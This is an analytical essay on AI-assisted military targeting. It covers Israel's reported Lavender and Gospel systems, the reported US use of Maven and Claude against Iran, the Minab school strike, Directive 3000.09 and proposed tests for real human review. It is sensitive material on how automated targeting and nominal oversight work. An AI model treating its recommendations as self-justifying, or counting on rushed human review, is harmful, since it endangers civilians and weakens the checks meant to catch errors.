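The military also claimed that Gospel reduced civilian casualties, while critics called the system unproven at best, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Even if each strike killed fewer civilians, total deaths could still rise if the air force carried out enough additional strikes. For example, if each strike killed half as many civilians but there were three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half.

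### Lavender and the scoring of people

Lavender scores people by how likely they seem to belong to an armed group. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that six Israeli intelligence officers said the military had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people for killing. The figure usually cited is 37,000, which one source gave as the peak, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which summarizes The Guardian's reporting. +972 had shared its sources' accounts with The Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so their reports are not independent.

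Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred how Lavender probably operates from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, and from a book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. The presentation describes a method called positive unlabeled learning. Engineers give a program data on people they already believe to be militants and on a much larger group whom nobody has classified. The program looks for what the first group has in common and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble it. Sariel's book suggests that the signs could include social contacts, sharing a chat group with a suspect, or changing phones repeatedly. Officers then set the score above which a person becomes a possible target.

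Human Rights Watch infers that the presentation describes Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The inference is reasonable, and it suggests a weakness in how the system identifies militants. A man may share a chat group with a militant because they are cousins, and many people change phones and addresses during a war. Signs that worked fairly well in peacetime could therefore point to many more of the wrong people once most of the population had fled.

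The best-known claims about Lavender concern human review of its targets. According to the part of the investigation quoted by Longreads (2024), officers could adopt its lists early in the war without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each person, only to confirm that the target was male, although the officers put the error rate at about 10%. Ynet reports that this rate came from a random sample, after which the military approved Lavender for extensive use. The Guardian's sources said that before the war, several people discussed each such target and a legal adviser signed it off.

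Yuval Abraham, who wrote the investigation, said in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources, and often four or five. A single disgruntled officer is therefore unlikely to have invented the story. But the 20-second figure is one person's description of their own habit, and six officers may not know what happened to their targets in other units.

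The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a written reply to The Guardian. It said the supposed system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. A spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also responded publicly to The Guardian's report, according to UPI (2024).

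In its reply, the IDF said that it does not use AI that identifies "terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether a person is one. This is hard to believe because the head of AI at Unit 8200 had publicly described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military first used in Gaza in 2021. The statement could still be true if the IDF had stopped using that tool by 2023, but the IDF did not say that it had.

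The two accounts of the checking are easier to reconcile, because a directive describes what analysts must do and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) also asks whether anyone vetted the targets again before they went to the team that handled the strike, in which case the 20 seconds would have been only a first look. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but accepts that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

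It is also unclear what the 10% error rate covers. +972 reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If 90% of 37,000 names were right, Lavender would have correctly identified 33,300 members of Hamas and the smaller Islamic Jihad, which would be a remarkable success. It seems more likely that the sample came from a shorter list with a higher cut-off. An error rate is of little use without the cut-off, because lowering the cut-off can add a larger share of wrong names. For example, if 90% of the 20,000 people with the highest scores were militants but only 60% of the next 17,000 were (both rates are invented), including all 37,000 would raise the share of wrong names from 10% to 24%, or 8,800 people.

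### Who else is in the building

A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerts operators when a marked person enters a place such as the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but did not confirm further technical details. The organization considers phone location too inaccurate for this purpose, since a phone may have changed hands and its position may be approximate.

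The military also used phones to estimate where civilians were. Its officers showed journalists a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each according to how many residents had left. They said the map helped them decide what actions to take and which weapons to use. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appears to be data from this system or a similar one in the code of the military's evacuation website, where somebody had apparently posted it by mistake. The population figures in the data were consistent with a census about ten years old.

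Such a map could undercount residents during a power cut. Suppose a block normally has 1,000 residents and 400 active phones, and the system now detects 100. It would estimate that 250 people remain. If half of the phones still in the block have flat batteries, the true number is 500. Israel had cut Gaza's electricity, so this error was foreseeable.

Commanders must decide how many civilian deaths to accept, even when the estimate of those deaths is correct. Abraham said his sources described permission to kill up to 20 civilians in a strike on a suspected junior militant. The IDF denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and said it does not strike when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. It later acknowledged to The New York Times that it had hit thousands of targets in a relatively short time and had adjusted its operational regulations, which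 it attributed to close fighting and the threat of further attacks.

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians, citing an Israeli intelligence database of 47,653 militants. According to Israel Hayom (2025), which accused the three outlets of distorting the data, the database listed about 8,900 of these militants as certainly or probably dead, at a time when total deaths were roughly 53,000. The calculation counts all the other dead as civilians, although some may have been fighters missing from the database.

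The figure is also weak evidence about whether software chose the wrong people, because it covers deaths from every cause in the war, including ground fighting. If every strike killed the militant it targeted and five civilian bystanders, 83% of the dead would be civilians. Rules about acceptable harm can therefore produce such a figure without any identification errors.

### Operation Epic Fury

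US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, officials told Bloomberg anonymously, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, instead gives that number for targets that AI systems recommended in the same period. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets. Forces may also strike targets that software did not propose, such as those a person put on a list years earlier.

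Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, made the main official statement on 11 March, after US forces had hit over 5,500 targets. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said, adding that AI tools could complete processes in seconds that used to take hours or even days. He did not name the tools or the processes, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. At a Pentagon briefing in April, he repeated that people were always in the loop (*US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026)).

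The Pentagon has linked Maven to the war more directly. Stanley said in written testimony to Congress that Epic Fury was validating the approach behind Maven. The evidence that Claude was used is weaker. DefenseScoop wrote only that US forces had "reportedly" used it. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports that President Trump had told agencies and contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. That order doesn't rule out Claude's use, since replacing software in classified systems takes time. But Kane and Chaudhry's claim that Claude generated targets goes well beyond what Cooper said. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco were more careful, writing that news stories and Central Command's statements "suggest" AI tools made the high tempo possible.

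Some of the help did not involve choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that his troops used AI "bots" to produce less classified versions of top-secret intelligence within seconds, so that drone operators could see it (Fortune (2026)). This fits Cooper's description well, and may save time without weakening any check on the target, as long as the bots leave out nothing the operators need.

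The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff used to take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which included assessing whether each target suited the aims of the operation. They said that before the attack on Iran, Maven helped to condense much of this work into minutes. This saving is more worrying because part of the work is judgement, not just moving data between systems.

### How much checking fits into the time

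If $P$ people are reviewing at any moment, day and night, and $N$ targets need approval each day, the average time for each target in seconds is

$$t = \frac{86{,}400\,P}{N}$$

If each check takes $c$ seconds, a reviewer can make at most $t/c$ checks per target. The following table applies the formula to the reported numbers of strikes. The numbers of reviewers are assumptions, because neither military has published them.

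| People reviewing at any moment | Gaza, first 35 days (about 429 targets a day) | Iran, first day (1,000 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes 22 seconds | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 10 | 34 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 2 hours 48 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |

Suppose it takes 20 seconds to confirm that the target's name and picture match, two minutes to find out how old the information is, five minutes to compare newer images, ten minutes to ask another analyst whether the site's use has changed, and ten more to estimate who is inside. Together, the five checks take a little over 27 minutes. A reviewer with 20 seconds can do only the first, and one with 14 minutes can do the first three.

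A check can also miss most errors because it tests for the wrong thing. If ten of the 100 names on a list are wrong and two of those ten belong to women, confirming that each target is male removes only those two. Eight of the remaining 98 names are still wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%.

The Cove calculated a ceiling of under 48 seconds per target for Iran, based on about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. That figure is the average interval between strikes. Treating it as a limit on review time assumes that one person reviewed every target and began only when the war did. A large staff could have spent weeks on the opening list.

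By the same reasoning, the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza look more like a choice than a necessity. At that speed, one person working without a break could approve 4,320 targets a day, about ten times as many as Israel struck. Three reviewers on duty at all times could have spent ten minutes on each target struck. Analysts actually had less time than that, because they had other work and probably reviewed many targets that nobody attacked. But if the officer's account is typical, the military could apparently have checked each target for longer without reducing the number of strikes.

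### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the Iranian city of Minab, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps site. They killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal investigation. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. The Trump administration at first blamed Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

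The school had once been part of the military compound. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the two, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. Others looked at the building in later years without updating that database. The database therefore still listed the building as a military site in February 2026.

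CNN's sources added that the Pentagon's target-development software had shown alerts that information needed rechecking, and that commanders in a hurry had ignored them. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that much of the intelligence for the opening targets was over ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. This order makes sense if fixed sites do not change, but they can, as the school's site did.

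It also helps explain why the alerts failed. If half of 1,000 targets carry a warning about old information, commanders can't tell from the warning which ones have become schools. At 30 minutes each, rechecking those 500 would take 250 hours, or a little over three eight-hour days for ten analysts. There would have been time for that before a war that the United States itself started, though perhaps not after an order to strike at once.

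Bloomberg's sources criticised some Central Command staff for relying heavily on Maven and expecting it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This resembles automation bias, except that the staff apparently trusted the absence of a warning rather than a label the software had produced. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school, and people had classified the site as military long before. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing indicated a fault in its software. It later added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

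A specialist might have noticed the school without any such tool. The Pentagon has civilian-harm teams that map where non-combatants are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. CNN reported that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one after cuts ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Officials told Bloomberg that no team member had reviewed the Minab site.

Anonymous sources disclosed all of these findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that by July the Pentagon had not released the results of an investigation it opened in March and had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. CNN and Bloomberg both report the old data, the haste and the staff cuts, which makes their accounts more credible, although some of the same officials may have spoken to both.

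In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission reported publicly that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where tungsten pellets killed 22 people at a sports complex and in nearby homes. The United States denied the findings, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Press accounts of the mission's report do not attribute either strike to a software error, and nothing published about the Lamerd strike appears to connect it with AI.

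### More careful approval or a formality?

Whether faster preparation leaves more time for checking depends on how many targets commanders want. Suppose a staff has 300 working hours a day and needs three hours to prepare each target, so it can prepare 100 a day. Software then cuts the preparation to ten minutes. If commanders still want 100 targets a day, the staff has almost three extra hours to check each one. If they want 1,000, it has eight minutes to check each one. If they also halve the staff, it can't prepare all 1,000 in a day.

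The evidence that machines freed people to check targets more carefully comes mainly from official statements. Cooper said the tools helped leaders "cut through the noise", and the IDF said its databases help analysts, who then verify each target themselves. This is plausible for some of the work, because an analyst who can see every report about a building on one screen is more likely to notice a contradiction. If Palantir's new tools work as the anonymous source said, software can also find errors that people miss. But neither military has published how long its reviewers took or how many targets they rejected.

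The evidence that approval was a formality is more specific, though its sources are mostly anonymous. The Israeli officers described what amounted to quotas, pressure from superiors for more targets, and a check that could catch only one kind of mistake. One called himself "a stamp of approval". In the American case, commanders reportedly skipped warnings, and the specialists who might have objected were mostly gone. This reading seems more likely for the first weeks in Gaza and the first day in Iran. It may not describe later months or every kind of target, because people who talk to reporters often have a complaint, and investigators look at strikes that went wrong.

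In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar makes the stronger claim that a tool that only displays information leaves people free to judge it, while one that produces finished target profiles removes the context they need, making their approval merely nominal. This describes the reported use of Lavender well, but it goes too far as a general rule, because an analyst with enough time and access can open the evidence behind a profile and look for what is missing. Applying the distinction also would not have protected the school in Minab, where people appear to have written the faulty record themselves.

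It is also hard to say how much the software is to blame in either war. Without it, the staffs might have approved fewer targets, or they might have struck just as many with even less information. Israel's rules on civilian deaths and Washington's cuts to its civilian-harm teams were human decisions that would have mattered with any technology.

### Records that would decide the question

The two militaries could settle much of this with records they may already hold, since their staffs do much of the work inside the software. For each target, the records would need to include whether a person or a program first proposed it, the date of the newest evidence, who reviewed the target and for how long, which files they opened, and which warnings anyone overrode. The number of reviewers on duty would replace the guesses in the table above.

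The rejection rate matters too, but a staff that rejects 1% of recommendations may be careless or may be receiving very good recommendations. A separate team could check this by thoroughly examining a random sample of approved targets without knowing what the first reviewers had decided. If it found 10% of them wrong, the original approval had been close to a formality. If it found almost none wrong, 20 seconds might have been enough, at least for identifying the target. Planting a few known errors in an exercise, as with a bad data-file entry for F-35 pilots, would also show how many the reviewers catch.

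As with the DASH crews, the most useful comparison would follow the same staff as the pace of targeting changed. If the software freed them to check more carefully, the time spent per target and the share of errors caught should have held steady or risen after it arrived. If the number of targets overwhelmed them, both should have fallen on the busiest days, and reports on who died in the strikes should show more mistakes from those days than from quiet ones.

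## Rules that require human judgement

Rules could oblige armed forces to keep such records and to give the people who approve strikes enough time to think. The main American rule on machines and the use of force is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It sets no minimum review time, and it may not apply to software like Maven.

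### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Its best-known rule is that both kinds must be designed to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Some of its other rules are more concrete. A weapon must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources.

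Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against a sudden or very heavy attack. Aegis on its automatic setting appears to fit this exemption. This exemption applies only to "materiel targets", but operators may mistake a crewed jet for a missile and hit it, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

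The directive doesn't explain what "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying this ambiguity over from the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association also noted the omission. According to the think tank CNAS (2023), the phrase had been a centrepiece of the US position in UN talks, so changing it would have had diplomatic consequences.

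A flexible word is defensible. A captain facing a missile raid can't follow the same procedure as staff planning a strike three days ahead, and a rule that a person must approve every shot would prohibit the automatic setting of Aegis. But the flexibility makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule. Past decisions could clarify the word, but the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

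The rule also mainly concerns design. A weapon must allow people to exercise judgement, but this doesn't guarantee that they will. A separate paragraph requires those who authorise or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, so this requirement also depends heavily on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

### Software that only advises

Maven probably falls under the directive's exclusion for systems "that are not weapon systems", because it carries no warhead and a person approves each fire order it sends.

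The directive would cover the same target-ranking program if engineers built it into an armed drone, because it would then be part of the weapon. Coverage therefore depends on where the software is installed, not on how strongly it influences the decision. The directive requires senior review for an autonomous weapon that picks targets, but not for a headquarters tool that recommends the same targets to people who approve them in 20 seconds.

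This gap matters because the directive's requirements would suit advisory software well. An auditable data source with a visible date might have helped the staff who approved the strike on the school in Minab. *Proportionality under Pressure*, a legal policy note (Dorsey, 2025), suggests that such software has received less scrutiny because people assume its errors don't matter much if a human will correct them. But a human can correct them only with enough time and information.

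The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also uncertain. Some weapons that armed forces field as semi-autonomous can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The Pentagon also has six tenets for "responsible AI", which apply to advisory tools as well as weapons. They come from a 2021 memo, not a binding instruction. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*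 (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage.

The same audit found problems across the department. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Directive 3000.09 relies on this plan for its rules on AI in weapons. In February the office in charge of the plan had filled three of its ten posts.

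### British and Israeli wording

In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain's Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This phrase is about as flexible as the American one, though "involvement" may be weaker than "judgement", because somebody who sets a weapon's limits hours beforehand is involved in the attack. British policy may be changing. 72news, a Russian news site, mentioned a Financial Times report that Britain might let AI choose targets, but a one-line mention is weak evidence.

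Israel's military has promised "meaningful human involvement" before it attacks a target that AI helped to select, according to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*. The article states that the military uses these systems only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that other people then corroborate the information and legal advisers review the attack. The promise clearly covers advisory software, which the American directive probably does not. But an officer who only confirms that a target is male, as one described doing in Gaza, is involved without judging whether the man is a militant.

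### What the law of war asks

Commanders also have duties under the law of war, whatever software they use. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the main rules. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept the basic principles as customary law.

- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects as such.
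- Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Lawyers judge these decisions by the standard of a reasonable commander. In the 2003 *Galić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander can therefore make an honest mistake without breaking the law, but can't be excused for a mistake that came from ignoring a warning on the screen.

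How much verification is feasible depends partly on the time available. A crew that appears to be under missile attack can check very little. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens its own time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument is persuasive for planned strikes on fixed targets, but it is harder to apply when a delay would let a mobile launcher fire, because the time pressure then comes partly from the enemy.

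Proportionality is difficult to turn into a calculation. Dorsey discusses the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a threshold for expected civilian deaths that armed forces use in assessing strikes. Suppose the threshold is ten and software expects eight deaths in each of two strikes, one on a commander directing rocket fire and the other on a junior courier. Both are below the threshold, but the second may still be unlawful because the threshold does not reflect how little that attack would achieve.

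An average can also hide the risk. If a building is empty nine times out of ten and otherwise holds 50 people, the expected number of deaths from a strike is five. A commander who sees only the average doesn't know there is a one-in-ten chance of killing 50 people, or that watching the door for an hour might rule that out. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, warns that relying too much on such models could make civilian harm seem normal.

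### A recommendation the commander cannot inspect

Suppose software identifies a house as a rocket workshop with 92% confidence and estimates that three civilians are inside. The commander cannot see how it reached either figure.

The 92% score is informative only if someone has tested how often houses with that score were really workshops, preferably in a similar town. Even then, the law sets no percentage above which an attack becomes acceptable. The commander still has to do whatever is feasible to verify the target, for example by asking for recent drone video. If the video shows people carrying rocket motors into the house, the commander has good grounds to treat the house as a military objective, even without understanding the software. An old report adds very little if the software has already used it.

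If there is no independent evidence and the strike can wait, approving it on the score alone would be hard to defend. If someone is launching rockets from the house's garden, people may die if the commander waits, but the launches are themselves evidence. An opaque recommendation can therefore be a lawful starting point, and how much more the commander must do depends on the other evidence and the harm that delay would cause.

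Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue more broadly in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that advisory systems have become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. The facts of their case study, Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza, are as disputed as the press accounts, but the legal argument doesn't depend on every detail.

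This could happen, for example, if the software leaves out a suitable target. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the 1977 treaty requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. If software selects 50 buildings from 5,000 and omits a remote depot that would have offered a similar advantage, a commander who carefully reviews all 50 still cannot choose the depot. Somebody therefore also has to ask how the software compiled the list.

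Pfaff partly answers the problem of opacity. When software describes the present, a commander who cannot see its inner workings can still base trust on where the data came from, how well the model did in tests and whether experts oversee it. He thinks these grounds help least with predictions. That seriously limits their use in judging proportionality, because the commander has to predict both the civilian harm and the military advantage.

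### The disputes of 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told agencies and contractors to stop doing business with the company, and the Pentagon prepared to move its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

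The Pentagon has a strong constitutional argument that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights. A force also can't safely depend on software that a company might withdraw during a war. On the other side, "any lawful use" permits a great deal, because the law doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons and the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. A company may also know better than its customer where its model is unreliable. Either way, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not stop a model from ranking targets for a person to approve, which is how US forces reportedly used Claude against Iran.

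In June Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which US forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The text doesn't name Anthropic. The words "prevent use" might also cover a model trained to refuse certain military tasks, depending on how agencies interpret them.

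The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The memorandum requires the update to respect the chain of command but does not mention human judgement. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid revision and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgement. No new version appears to be public.

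The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with its targeting manual in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, the manual envisages moving from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would shift the human from in the loop to on the loop. The manual also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two positions are compatible if the manual describes the future and the reply describes current practice.

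A Senate panel approved provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI for the annual defence policy bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive to address many of the same issues, but it is less specific and leaves more to the department. The Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass.

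International talks have moved more slowly. Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2013. A 2024 draft defined these as systems that identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention, so the definition would exclude software that waits for a person's approval. At talks in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those that opposed them, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Because every member has to agree, the conference agreed only to two more years of work on proposals, which need not be binding.

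In December 2024, the UN General Assembly opened a wider discussion of military AI that can include advisory software. When the discussion continued in June 2026, Human Rights Watch argued that decision support can degrade the judgement needed to comply with the law, and that ordinary tests and simulations can only partly assess AI systems. The discussion has not yet produced binding rules on decision support.

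### Commanders have never checked everything

The main objection to all these rules is that a person can approve an attack without exercising judgement. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. The officer in Gaza who called himself "a stamp of approval" would have satisfied any rule that only required a human in the loop.

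The usual reply is that commanders have always relied on people and instruments they couldn't fully check. No general has personally examined every photograph behind a target list, and few captains could explain how their radar filters out echoes from the waves. The law requires commanders to make reasonable use of the available information, and has never required them to redo their staff's work.

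Software may help commanders to meet this duty. The Red Cross summary of Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* notes that the law calls for decisions based on information from all available sources, and that some people expect AI to allow wider and quicker analysis. A commander who bombed a school after ignoring a reliable tool that would have identified it could also have acted unreasonably. But the summary also reports warnings about relying too much on opaque and biased systems.

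The reply shows that a commander need not understand every calculation, but it doesn't justify accepting every recommendation that looks professional. A commander can ask an analyst how she knows that a house is a workshop, and she can admit that she is guessing. A language model can also answer, but its explanation may not describe how it reached the recommendation. Radar measures a few physical quantities with errors that engineers have studied for decades, while a score for "likely militant" depends on how people behave, and a war can change that. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake about thousands of people, whereas a careless analyst usually handles far fewer cases.

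Human staff don't always deserve trust either. On *Vincennes*, the captain's adviser passed on a false report that an aircraft was descending because he trusted his colleagues. It therefore makes sense to ask, for both people and software, whether somebody has a real chance to discover an error before the attack.

### Four practical tests

A Defense News article, quoted by the Russian news site APN, asks whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. Records would let outsiders check the answer. Each of these tests is useful, but a staff could also pass it on paper:

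| Test | What to look for | How a staff could pass without exercising judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes spent on each target, especially on the busiest days | Leave the file open while doing other work |
| Evidence | Access to the original images and reports, with their dates and sources | Provide access but never open the files |
| Authority to refuse | Reviewers can reject or delay a strike without harming their careers | Allow refusals but reward people for approving more targets |
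| Records | Who checked the target, what they opened and why they approved it | Log a click and paste in a standard reason |

The tests work better together. A record of which files a reviewer opened shows whether the reviewer spent the time looking at evidence. A record of refusals and later promotions can show whether people were free to say no. These tests don't prove that the judgement was good, so random rechecks of approved targets would still be necessary.

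A commander can usually detect a high error rate in a tool's or a staff's work without rechecking every target. Suppose a staff approves 200 targets and 20 of them are wrong. A thorough review of 20 targets chosen at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If only two of the 200 are wrong, the chance falls to 19%, so a sample without errors would be a poor reason to stop checking the other 180.
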